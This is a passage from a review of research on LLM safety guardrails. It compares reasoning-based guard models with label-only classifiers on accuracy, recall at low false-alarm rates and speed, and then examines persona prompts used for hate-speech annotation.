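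With its full training, GuardReasoner scored about 0.6 points higher than either of Na's Llama versions, but that training included three passes through the data followed by preference training. A label-only model might also improve with longer training, as the ModernBERT encoder did, reaching 83.4.

### Does the reasoning produce the verdict?

If reasoning doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, it may be a justification added after the fact. Na looked for signs of this in the trained reasoning guard.

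The first test regenerated the reasoning several times per input and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original verdict on 5.08% of inputs. The other test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. Na fitted it to the state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to states from earlier in the reasoning. The probe gave "harmful" an average probability of about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the end. The information that decides the verdict therefore seems to be present before the model has written much.

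GuardReasoner's training makes this plausible. GPT-4o wrote the training examples to support labels it had been given, and preference training rewards reasoning that ends in the right label, whether or not the steps were needed to reach it. A model can do well in both kinds of training by choosing a label from the text alone and then writing reasoning that fits it.

Neither test settles the matter. Sound reasoning would also produce stable verdicts. Na needed to compare the verdict before any reasoning with the verdict after it, but regenerating the reasoning only compares verdicts that all follow some reasoning. The probe comes closer, but a flat average can hide individual inputs that moved in opposite directions, and a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. The accuracy result is stronger evidence, because whatever the reasoning changed, it helped about as often as it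 hurt.

Na limits the finding to reasoning that a small model learned by fine-tuning, which excludes large models that reason at length or look things up. The paper's conclusion also mentions 3B models, but for those Na compared the released GuardReasoner-3B with the small encoder, not two versions of one base model. The benchmarks may also be too easy for reasoning to help much. A single linear measure of the encoder's internal representation already ranks a harmful item above a harmless one 93% of the time, so reasoning may have little to add. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that have several dependent conditions, which none of these benchmarks tests.

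Na also argues that a heavier reasoning guard is not more robust. LeanGuard still had an F1 of 80.6 after Na corrupted 30% of its training labels. This shows that the encoder is robust, but not that it is more robust than GuardReasoner, because Na did not train a reasoning guard on corrupted labels.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

In the November 2026 comparison, a reasoning model nearly matched the Iris classifier on F1 but caught far less harm when false alarms had to be rare. A study from Apple had found the same problem a year earlier.

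In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 8B model on GuardReasoner's examples, including the reasoning, and ran it in two modes. With reasoning on, the model wrote its analysis and then a label. With reasoning off, the researchers filled in its answer up to the label, so the next word had to be "Safe" or "Unsafe". In both modes, the score was the probability of "Unsafe" relative to "Safe".

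At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model was 80.6% accurate with reasoning and 76.9% without it, but with reasoning it also flagged 15.3% of the harmless text. When the researchers raised the cut-off until only 1% of harmless text was flagged, recall fell to 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning lowered recall on all nine test sets.

Suppose a platform screens 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guard performs as it did in these tests.

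| Harmless messages flagged | False alarms | Harmful messages caught, reasoning on | Harmful messages caught, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 37 | 198 |
| 1% | 990 | 138 | 400 |
| 5% | 4,950 | 460 | 626 |
| 15.3% (cut-off of 0.5, reasoning on) | 15,147 | 769 | – |

At a 1% false positive rate, moderators receive 990 false alarms whether or not the guard reasons first. They also receive 400 harmful messages without reasoning, about 29% of all flagged messages, and 138 with it, about 12%. At the ordinary cut-off, the reasoning guard catches more, but 19 of every 20 flags are false.

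The exact figures depend on the cut-off, which the researchers chose separately for each test set, whereas a platform would use one cut-off for everything. Some sets are also small. AegisSafetyTest has 359 items, so 1% of its harmless messages is at most three, and one unusual message could change the result a lot.

#### Why the scores stop being useful

Without reasoning, the model gave many messages scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes were often in that range. After reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of messages it had got wrong. The researchers tracked this change by stopping the reasoning after each word and asking for the label. In one case, an untuned Llama 8B gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start and 99% by the end.

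The same rise appeared on average across false alarms, including in the fine-tuned model. Part of it is a selection effect, because a message only counts as a false alarm if its final score is high, whatever its starting score. The rise also seems to conflict with the flat probe readings in LeanGuard's study, but the two findings are consistent if the text alone already tilts the model towards a label and the reasoning then makes the model nearly certain of it. That can't be true of every message, since the one that went from 9% to 99% switched labels.

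Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so pushing them all towards 0 and 1 without changing their order would not affect it. Recall falls when mistaken flags score as high as correct ones, because no cut-off can then remove the mistaken flags and keep the correct ones.

At the cut-off of 0.5, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful text and flagged 15.3% of harmless text. If the scores of the flagged messages were in random order, raising the cut-off until only 1% of harmless text was flagged would reduce the catches in the same proportion, to about 5%. The model actually caught 13.8% at that level, so the scores held some information about which flags were correct, but not much.

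Na found a similar gap between LeanGuard and a GuardReasoner model. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the GuardReasoner model caught 10.1%. The two models also differ in design and size, so the gap fits the pattern Apple found but may not be due to reasoning.

#### Models that reason without special training

Chegini and colleagues ran the same comparison on general models that had not been trained as guards. For models that reason by default, they turned reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section.

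| Model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on | Recall, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Llama 8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |

Reasoning lowered recall in every row. The paper's title says that reasoning improves accuracy, but here it lowered the accuracy of two of the five models and barely changed QwQ's.

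Without reasoning, Llama 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe messages. Reasoning corrected 705 of those verdicts and turned only 63 correct "safe" verdicts into false alarms. Since overall accuracy still fell, the model must also have passed more harmful text. Reasoning mostly made the model more lenient, much as in the profanity tests in the previous section. It also changed many verdicts, so an untrained model's reasoning does not always just justify an answer it has already settled on.

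#### Asking the model how sure it is

An operator who cannot access a model's internal probabilities could instead ask it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, and recall at a 1% false positive rate was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. With the same prompts but scores taken from the probability of the label, recall was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

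On three test sets, stated confidence had zero recall in both modes. The model tends to use only a few values, so large groups of messages get the same score. If more than 1% of harmless messages share the top value, no cut-off can catch the harmful messages in that group without also flagging more than 1% of harmless ones. The two kinds of score otherwise ranked messages in a broadly similar order, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, but agreement over the whole range is evidently a poor guide to the top 1%.

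#### Repairs

The most promising fix is to run the model both with and without reasoning and average the two scores. A harmless message that scores 0.99 with reasoning may score only 0.4 without it, and its average of about 0.7 ranks it below messages that score high both ways. These results cover safety judgments by general models without special training.

| Model | Accuracy: on / off / average | Recall at 1% false positives: on / off / average |
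|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 77.7 / 80.0 / 79.0 | 29.5 / 31.8 / 31.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9 / 78.6 / 79.2 | 21.7 / 33.5 / 34.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.9 / 79.4 / 81.8 | 30.4 / 32.6 / 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.8 / 80.5 / 82.2 | 24.1 / 36.1 / 33.0 |

Averaging recovers most of the lost recall and usually keeps the higher accuracy. But compared with leaving reasoning off, it adds at most about one point of recall, and with the largest Qwen model it loses three. Averaging helped most clearly in a different task, checking whether an answer agrees with a source document. On one set of questions about COVID-19, it caught 79.2% of unsupported answers, compared with 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Chegini and colleagues did not report averaging for the fine-tuned guard, where the loss was greatest. To use averaging, an operator also has to pay for reasoning on every message.

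An easier change is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is, say, 90% certain. On the ToxicChat dataset, this raised QwQ's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but turning reasoning off still worked better overall.

### Why Apple found an accuracy gain and LeanGuard did not

The Apple and LeanGuard studies both trained Llama models on GuardReasoner's examples. Apple's model was 3.7 points more accurate with reasoning, while LeanGuard's test found no difference. The results probably differ mainly because the studies removed the reasoning in different ways.

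Na trained a separate label-only model. Chegini and colleagues trained one model, always with reasoning, and then made it skip the reasoning at inference, so it had not been trained to give a label directly. Comparing the same Llama 8B before and after fine-tuning shows the effect.

| Llama 8B | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy after | 80.6% | 76.9% |
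| Recall at 1% false positives, before | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Recall at 1% false positives, after | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the model was more accurate without reasoning. Training it to reason first raised its accuracy with reasoning and lowered its accuracy without it. The "gain from reasoning" is the difference between these two accuracies after training.

The cut-off may also explain some of the lower accuracy without reasoning. After fine-tuning, the model ranked messages better without reasoning. It scored a random harmful message above a random harmless one 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.5% with reasoning. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the figure without reasoning was 95.0%, yet accuracy at the cut-off of 0.5 was only 66.6%. Scores that separate the groups so well should allow much higher accuracy with a better cut-off. Apple's accuracy comparison therefore partly reflects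 how well 0.5 suits each mode.

The table also suggests that fine-tuning on this kind of reasoning caused most of the loss of recall in Apple's headline result. Reasoning lowered Llama's recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 2 points before fine-tuning and by 26 points after it. Reasoning also lowered recall by more than 20 points in QwQ and K2-Think, which had no guard training but had already been trained extensively to reason.

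In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of the chip company NVIDIA trained their models separately, as Na did, but at Apple's model size, using Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for WildGuard's training data, again with the correct labels supplied. On standard benchmarks, the model trained with reasoning had an F1 of 84.1, and the model trained on labels alone had 83.2. Reasoning may therefore give a small gain at 8B that a 1B model is too weak to show, but that gain is far smaller than the 16 points in GuardReasoner's own comparison.

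Sreedhar and colleagues then trained a model in both modes, with reasoning on half the examples and labels alone on the rest. Training in both modes avoids the weakness in Apple's test. The model's F1 was 84.6 with reasoning and 84.7 without. Both scores are above the label-only model's 83.2, which suggests that training on written reasoning can help even if the finished guard outputs only labels.

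Longer reasoning didn't help on the standard benchmarks either. A model trained to write one sentence of reasoning did as well as one that wrote about fifteen. That sentence added 35% to the time per query, while full reasoning added 171%.

Reasoning helped more when the policy changed. On two benchmarks that supply their own rules, F1 rose from 84.5 without reasoning to 87.8 with it. Nearly all of the increase came from CoSA, where F1 rose from 81.8 to 88.2. CoSA's policies can contradict those a guard learned in training, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. On the other benchmark, whose rules overlap more with ordinary safety policies, the gain was half a point. Much of the advantage under custom rules also disappeared when the guard reasoned in a single sentence.

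This fits the pattern in prompted models, where the detail of the policy mattered a lot. A guard that applies one fixed policy can learn the boundary from labels, but when an operator writes new rules, the guard has to work out how they apply. There, the model trained in both modes scored 86.8 with reasoning on and 85.5 with it off. GuardReasoner's benchmarks include almost no tasks that require applying new rules.

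### Images and replies that are still being written

Na's *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (July 2026) extended the question to images. GuardReasoner's successor, GuardReasoner-VL, takes images as well as text and also reasons first. Na trained ResponseGuard, a 2B label-only guard, on the same public examples with the reasoning removed, and compared it with the 3B version of GuardReasoner-VL.

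| Test | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' replies, all | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Users' prompts, all | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Prompts, text only | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Prompts, harmful images | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| Prompts, images from the SPA-VL dataset | 82.4 | 86.5 |

*F1 for the harmful class.*

ResponseGuard was slightly ahead on replies and behind on prompts, mostly because of the images. The two guards have different base models and training objectives, so none of these differences measures the effect of reasoning alone.

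Na suspects that the guards' trouble with images lies in perception. Both guards read images through a component that stayed fixed during training, and GuardReasoner-VL gave the image about 6% of its attention when producing a verdict, compared with 47% if attention were spread evenly. But a weakness common to both guards would explain why both have trouble with images, not why the reasoning guard does better on them. Na did not test training that component, and adding a trainable path for images did not change the overall score.

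Regenerating the reasoning changed 2.5% of GuardReasoner-VL's verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Its reasoning therefore influences the verdict most on images, where the model also has its largest lead. That could be a coincidence, but it is also possible that reasoning helps with images.

The problem at low false-alarm rates was even clearer than in the text-only guards. GuardReasoner-VL gave 99.8% of items a score of practically 0 or 1, so an operator could change almost nothing by moving the threshold.

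Speed matters more for replies than for prompts because a chatbot's answer appears while the model is still writing it. GuardReasoner-VL took about 10 seconds per verdict on Na's hardware, and ResponseGuard took about 0.07 seconds. ResponseGuard can therefore check a reply after every sentence and stop it partway. In a test, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful replies, typically after 7% of the text, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 replies were harmful, that setting would cut off more than 28,000 harmless answers. An operator would need a much stricter threshold for interrupting, and Na doesn't report how many harmful replies the guard would still stop in time.

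### Reasoning in hidden states

If the problem with reasoning is the time it takes to write, a guard model could do the extra computation without writing the reasoning out. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, May 2026) presents such a guard, CoLaGuard.

A language model normally turns its internal state into a word, then reads that word back in before producing the next one. CoLaGuard skips the word for six steps and feeds the internal state, a long list of numbers, back in directly. The researchers first trained Llama models on GuardReasoner's examples with written reasoning. They then replaced the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time, retraining the model after each change, until only the hidden steps and the labels were left. Because models normally take words as input, they can behave erratically when given raw internal states. CoLaGuard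 therefore blends each state with a weighted average of the words the model was likely to write next. Without this blending, F1 fell from 83.8 to 81.8.

The 8B version of CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's F1 on tests of harmful prompts and replies (83.78 against 83.77), but took 0.34 seconds per query compared with GuardReasoner's 4.4.

GuardReasoner's developers reported only 0.036 seconds for the same model, compared with 0.014 seconds for a label-only version. They used software that processes many queries at once, so their figure is probably the total time divided by the number of queries, while Sai and colleagues' figure is closer to how long one user would wait. Reasoning therefore seems to multiply the processing time per query by about 2.6 for an operator with a full queue, and to add several seconds to a single user's wait.

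The hidden steps do seem to affect the verdict. Sai and colleagues took the finished CoLaGuard and cut the steps short:

| Hidden steps | F1 | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.9 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 82.3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 82.4 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 83.8 | 0.34 |

They also compared the internal states for harmful and harmless text. On average, the two sets of states moved further apart with each step. In the version without blending, the states were already apart at the start and changed little afterwards, much like the early verdicts that Na's probe detected in written reasoning.

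When a guard model's reasoning is hidden, moderators can't read it, and any bias the model picked up from its training examples is harder to notice. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a later design, LR-GUARD, that tries to avoid these problems. It compares a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt in hidden steps, but can reconstruct a written version of its reasoning when someone needs one.

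CoLaGuard's results don't show that a guard needs reasoning in any form. The only label-only guard that Sai and colleagues timed and scored alongside it was Llama Guard 3, which was trained on different data. Unlike Na, they did not train a label-only model on GuardReasoner's examples. CoLaGuard's score with zero hidden steps can't replace that control, because the model was trained to use six. Apple's fine-tuned model was at the same disadvantage when it had to answer without its reasoning.

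## Personas as hate speech annotators

A persona prompt tells the model to label text as a particular kind of person would, such as a woman, a conservative or a Muslim. Researchers use personas for two purposes and often confuse them. The first is accuracy, which means bringing the model closer to a label that everyone is supposed to share, usually the majority vote of a mixed group of annotators. The second is representation, which means reproducing how a particular group judges, including where it disagrees with the majority.

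Accuracy and representation need different tests. To test accuracy, researchers only need to compare how often the persona prompt and a plain prompt match the shared label on the same posts. To test representation, they need labels from members of the group. A "woman" persona should match women's labels better than both a plain prompt and a "man" persona do. If it beats only the plain prompt, the persona may just have made the model better at recognising hate speech in general. The two aims can also conflict, since a persona that always matched the majority would be wrong about women on every post where most women disagree with the majority.

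### Do personas make the labels more accurate?

*Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh et al., 2024), an early study, tested 23 personas covering gender, ethnicity, politics, religion and education on GPT-3.5 and the smaller FlanT5-XXL. Newer models have replaced both, but the results show how much the wording of a persona can matter. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to suppose that it was a person with a given trait, its agreement with the majority label ranged from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.61 across personas and averaged 0.52, the same as with no persona.

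In another version of the prompt, a person with the trait had already labelled the post. FlanT5 flagged 39–61% of posts, depending on the trait, when that label was "hateful", and at most 3% when it was "non-hateful". The model was mostly repeating the label in the prompt, regardless of the trait.

Masud and colleagues also told the models which country a post came from. With FlanT5, this improved agreement with annotators in all five countries they studied. GPT-3.5 agreed better with annotators in the United States, Britain and Australia than with those in South Africa and Singapore. A country cue isn't really a persona, because it describes the post rather than the judge. They also compared each country's cue with no cue rather than with other countries' cues, so the improvement may mean only that FlanT5 got better at the task.

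More recent models differ in how they respond to personas. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 21 single-attribute personas, having them sort 500 social media posts into normal, offensive and hateful. Most personas brought Mistral-Medium closer to the human labels, all of them made Qwen3-32B worse, and GPT-OSS-120B barely changed. The abstract reports that personas improved hate speech classification and worsened rationales, but the improvement in classification was mainly in Mistral-Medium.

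The personas that scored best included "male", "white", "right-wing", "atheist" and "not lonely". All three models tended to exaggerate how bad a post was, and these personas exaggerated less. On this dataset, anything that makes a model more lenient is likely to improve its score, so the result doesn't show that such people are better judges of hate speech.

On a dataset where the model misses a lot of hate, leniency should have the opposite effect, and an experiment from October 2025 fits that prediction. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues used 1,200 machine-written statements about six minorities. Many of the statements were prejudiced but contained no slurs. For each minority, they compared an in-group persona, who belongs to the targeted group, with an out-group persona, such as a man judging statements about women. The simple prompt only named the persona's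 identity. For the enriched prompt, software picked keywords from the statement, looked them up on Wikipedia and used the results to write a detailed character with relevant beliefs and experiences.

| Target | In-group, simple | Out-group, simple | No persona | In-group, enriched | Out-group, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 76.3 | 75.5 | 79.5 | 80.9 | 85.7 |
| Mexicans | 58.5 | 56.3 | 63.9 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
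| Muslims | 64.8 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 63.7 | 57.9 |
| Jews | 63.1 | 62.7 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 60.2 |
| LGBTQ people | 63.9 | 57.4 | 66.9 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Women | 68.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 82.2 | 73.1 |

*F1 of Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.*

With the simple prompt, the in-group persona beat the out-group persona for all six targets, which Gajewska and colleagues present as support for matching the judge to the target. But for three of the targets the gap is about a point on some 200 statements, so a few different verdicts could reverse it. The plain prompt, with no persona, beat both simple personas for every target, which contradicts the paper's description of it as typically falling between the two. Without a persona, Gemini already missed 33% to 62% of the hateful statements, depending on the target, and every simple persona made it miss more.

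With enrichment, the in-group persona beat the plain prompt for four of the six targets, by more than 11 points on statements about LGBTQ people. But the enriched persona also included background information from Wikipedia that the plain prompt lacked, and the researchers did not test that text without a persona. The in-group advantage was also less consistent. On statements about Black people, the enriched white persona did better than the enriched Black one. With GPT-4.1-mini, the other model, the in-group persona did better for four of the six targets.

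These results measure accuracy against labels from crowd workers in general, not specifically from members of the six minorities. Even if the in-group personas had clearly been more accurate, this would not have shown that they judge as members of those groups do.

### Political personas and hidden shifts

A persona that leaves accuracy unchanged can still change which posts a platform removes. The most detailed study of political personas, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle et al., 2025), demonstrated this. Researchers at the University of Queensland started with 200,000 short machine-written descriptions of people and had each of six models answer the Political Compass Test, a 62-question survey, in the role of each person. The test places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model,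 the researchers kept 400 personas with extreme positions and used them to moderate hateful text or memes.

In the three text models, average accuracy was 0.3 to 1.3 points higher with personas than without. Two of the three image models lost about a point or less. The third, a small Qwen model, fell from 63.8% to 57.3% and found fewer than 10% of hateful memes when given personas. The paper's conclusion that personas have little or no effect on headline performance therefore doesn't hold for every model.

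The text models' accuracy was stable across personas, but the balance between missed hate speech and false alarms shifted. Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 73.8% and a precision of 51.1% with personas from the authoritarian right, compared with 83.5% and 49.5% with personas from the libertarian left. These figures imply that in 10,000 posts, the left-wing personas would catch about 210 more hateful posts but raise about 310 more false alarms. The extra catches offset most of the extra false alarms, so accuracy differed by only one point.

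The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that people had labelled as hateful towards a political group. Since every post was hateful, the share flagged is the recall.

| Target of the post | Llama 8B, left persona | Llama 8B, right persona | Llama 70B, left persona | Llama 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Communists | 65% | 43% | 69% | 55% |
| Democrats | 55% | 42% | 65% | 49% |
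| Left-wingers | 61% | 42% | 61% | 41% |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| Conservatives | 56% | 42% | 54% | 62% |

Left-wing personas were stricter about everything in the small Llama, while in the large Llama and Qwen2.5 32B each side was stricter about attacks on itself. The difference between the two Llamas suggests that larger models play partisan roles more fully, though some of the difference may arise because each model had its own set of 400 personas.

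The study has since appeared in a journal. IT Brief Australia's *Queensland study finds ideological bias in AI moderation* (2026) reports that the models did not simply become stricter or looser across the board, which is true of the two larger text models but not of the 8B one. Professor Gianluca Demartini, who led the work, described the larger models as judging "criticism" of their own side more harshly, but the test used posts that people had labelled as hateful, not ordinary political criticism.

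Civelli and colleagues show that an operator who adds a political persona can introduce a partisan bias that isn't visible in an accuracy figure. They did not compare the personas with real left-wing and right-wing annotators, so their results don't show whether people with those politics would have made the same decisions.

### What personas do well

The best evidence for personas concerns variety in the labels. A model given the same plain prompt many times produces nearly the same labels, whereas human annotators disagree. *Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024) drew 1,000 personas from the collection the Queensland team used, including a retiree in the Auckland suburbs who likes Sunday barbecues. Two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Qwen2, labelled 571 posts as toxic or not, once in each role and 1,000 times without a role.

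The researchers measured variety by the spread of F1 scores across runs. In both models, the spread was much wider with personas. When they ran the highest-, middle- and lowest-scoring personas 30 more times, the personas kept almost exactly the same order, so the differences came from the descriptions and not from the randomness in how a model picks its words. Personas with similar descriptions also tended to label alike, though less so in Mistral than in Qwen.

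Fröhling and colleagues tested whether they could steer the labels in a chosen direction by adding the word "black" or "conservative" to persona descriptions that mentioned neither race nor politics. Earlier research on human annotators had found that conservatives rate friendly uses of the n-word among Black speakers as more racist than other people do. The personas reproduced this pattern. For one such greeting, Qwen's average toxicity rating on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.3 points lower with the Black personas than with the conservative ones. With a Black persona, the model apparently recognised that the word was not an insult there.

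The average effects were much smaller. On posts in African-American English, Qwen's mean rating was 3.39 with Black personas and 3.43 with conservative ones. On posts attacking Black people, Qwen's Black personas gave slightly higher ratings than its conservative ones, as expected, but Mistral's gave slightly lower ratings. Only Qwen's shifts on the attacking posts were statistically significant. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Fröhling and colleagues write that the effects of personas align with differences between human annotators. The results on individual posts support that claim better than the averages do.

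More variety did not make the labels more accurate. With Mistral, runs without a persona generally matched the human majority better than runs with one, while with Qwen the typical persona did slightly better. Majority votes among groups of up to 100 personas were no closer to the human labels in larger groups than in smaller ones. This suggests that the personas shared many of the model's errors, which voting can't remove.

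It is also hard to predict which personas will do well. The best ones in Mistral tended to be "appreciative" or to seek and offer advice, whereas the best ones in Qwen were critical and sceptical, and Qwen personas that offered advice did worse. An operator would therefore have to choose personas again for every new model.

### Personality types in people and models

A persona may consistently affect a model in the opposite way from how the same trait affects people. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types using four pairs of letters. One pair separates "Thinking" types (T), who are supposed to decide by analysis, from "Feeling" types (F), who are supposed to give more weight to people and emotions. The researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire has limited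 scientific validity and use it mainly as a structured way to vary a persona.

In the first step, 293 students and university staff judged 20 tweets, ten of which the original annotators had labelled hateful and ten merely offensive. The five MBTI types that flagged the most tweets were all Feeling types, led by ESFP at 67.5%. The Thinking types ISTJ and ESTP flagged fewer than half, as did ESFJ, a Feeling type. Each of the 16 types had only about 18 people on average, so the figure for any one type is uncertain.

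Yuan and colleagues then gave the 16 types to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets with about 22,000 posts between them. The prompt named the type and included its official description. On the largest dataset, all four models leaned further towards answering "yes, this is hate speech" with Thinking personas than with Feeling personas, the reverse of the main pattern in the survey. The descriptions may explain this. A model might take a "caring" or "cooperative" character to be forgiving, whereas a caring person might be quicker to object on behalf of the victim.

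Small changes in persona sometimes had very large effects. ENFP and ESFP differ by one letter, yet Qwen2.5 gave them different labels on 63% of the tweets in that dataset. The types were much closer together among the survey respondents, and the researchers conclude that the models exaggerate personality. They did not compare the personas with a plain prompt in these tests, so the results don't show whether any type improved accuracy. But on one dataset, containing only posts that annotators from all five countries had called hateful, Ministral 8B often missed 70% or more, and a persona's influence is a minor problem in comparison.

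### Personas compared with the people they describe

The most direct test of whether personas represent demographic groups uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 136,000 labels from about 8,000 annotators who also described themselves. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) gave Solar, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, the attributes of the annotator behind every label and asked the model to judge the same post. They chose Solar from four models partly because personas changed its answers the most.

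The study then compared annotators who had an attribute with those who lacked it, separately for each group that the posts targeted. This gave 1,950 combinations, such as Christian annotators judging posts about bisexual people. Human annotators differed significantly in 900 of the combinations, and the personas in 65. Both sets contained the same number of labels, so a lack of data can't explain the gap. The model mostly gave the same label whichever persona it was given.

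The researchers also checked whether the remaining differences went the right way. They calculated a bias intensity for each combination:

I = (O − U) / (O + U)

O is the number of disagreements in which annotators with the attribute gave the more severe label, and U is the number in which they gave the less severe one. If a group is stricter in 80 disagreements and more lenient in 20, I is 0.6. Both people and personas showed a significant bias in 36 combinations. The correlation between their intensities was −0.105, so people's biases barely predicted those of the personas. Correlations were similarly weak for the other three models.

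The personas were better at reproducing how often a bias occurred, with a correlation of 0.49. Some individual biases also matched. For example, male annotators and male personas both labeled posts about gay people more severely than others did. But an operator who relied on such matches would need human labels to tell which were real, and the personas were supposed to make those labels unnecessary.

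#### Disagreement between groups

In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) tested three other models on the same corpus: Llama 3.1 8B, Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B. They first examined whether personas disagree with each other as much as the corresponding groups of people do. For each pair of groups, they calculated Cohen's kappa between the two groups' majority labels and did the same for the two personas. In a variation called vicarious prompting, each persona predicted how the other group would judge. For example, a model in the role of a man was asked whether women would find a comment hateful.

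| Pair | People | Nemo, own view | Llama, own view | Llama, other group's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Nemo comes close to the human figures on every pair except politics, but when Piot and Parapar compared its personas with actual labels from the opposite group, agreement was no better than chance (kappa between −0.10 and −0.02). Nemo's "man" and "woman" agreed with each other about as often as men and women do, but not about the same comments. Agreement between two annotators doesn't show that either can recognize hate speech, since they would also agree if both judged comments by length. These results are evidence against Piot and Parapar's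 suggestion that Nemo may be the best choice where group differences matter.

#### Attacks on one's own group

The next test was whether a persona judges differently when a comment attacks its own group, measured by the change in the group's agreement with everyone else. Black annotators' kappa with other annotators was 0.20 higher on comments about Black people than on other comments, and gay annotators showed a similar rise. For men, women and white annotators, kappa was 0.15 to 0.21 lower on comments about their own group. Kappa also rose for Llama's Black and gay personas, by 0.08 and 0.33, but none of the three models reproduced the overall pattern.

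This measure doesn't show whether a group is more sensitive in the ordinary sense. For example, women's agreement with everyone else would fall whether they flagged many more attacks on women than others did or many fewer.

#### Judging on another group's behalf

Vicarious prompting produced the most encouraging result. Llama's kappa with women's labels was 0.17 when it answered as a man and 0.44 when it predicted women's views while still in that role. Agreement with the other group improved in nine of the ten directions that Piot and Parapar tested. For Nemo and Qwen 3, agreement stayed close to chance.

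The gain is less impressive because Llama's agreement with the overall majority usually rose too, so Llama had largely become better at the task in general. It may also only have recovered performance it lost when given the persona. With no persona, Llama's agreement with the human majority was already between 0.50 and 0.73, while its vicarious predictions' agreement with the other group's labels was between 0.39 and 0.51. The two tests used different sets of comments, so the ranges are only roughly comparable.

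Llama's vicarious predictions for men and women also agreed with each other far more than men and women do (0.86 against 0.65). Piot and Parapar recognise that agreement above the human level may mean the model understates real differences. This might not matter for accuracy, but it is a failure of representation.

#### How much to put in a persona

Describing the annotator in more detail does not always improve a model's agreement with human ratings. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested five models with every combination of the attributes recorded for the annotators. For toxicity there were eight, including age, race, religion and politics. Four of the five models agreed best with the human ratings when the prompt gave one to three attributes, and none did best with all eight. Mistral 7B gained most, from a kappa of 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 with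 LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On a separate test of offensiveness, race was the only attribute that helped any model, and three models did best with no attributes.

Eight attributes allow 255 combinations, so the best one would probably look somewhat better than the plain prompt by luck alone. An operator would have to pick a combination using one set of posts and check that it still does better on another.

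Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that the attributes that most affected people's labels were not the ones that most helped the models. Attributes tended to help when their subgroups, such as liberals and conservatives, treated the same words as signs of toxicity. This is odd if personas are meant to capture how subgroups differ, and it suggests that some of the gains came from better labelling overall rather than better imitation of each group.

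Tuning the prompts may not be enough either. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) reports that performance still differed between personas under every method tested. Demographic personas are also limited in what they could achieve. Civelli and colleagues cite Hu and Collier's finding that persona attributes often explain less than 10% of the variation in people's labels on subjective tasks. Women disagree with each other about what is hateful, and a single "woman" persona cannot represent both sides.

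### Functional roles

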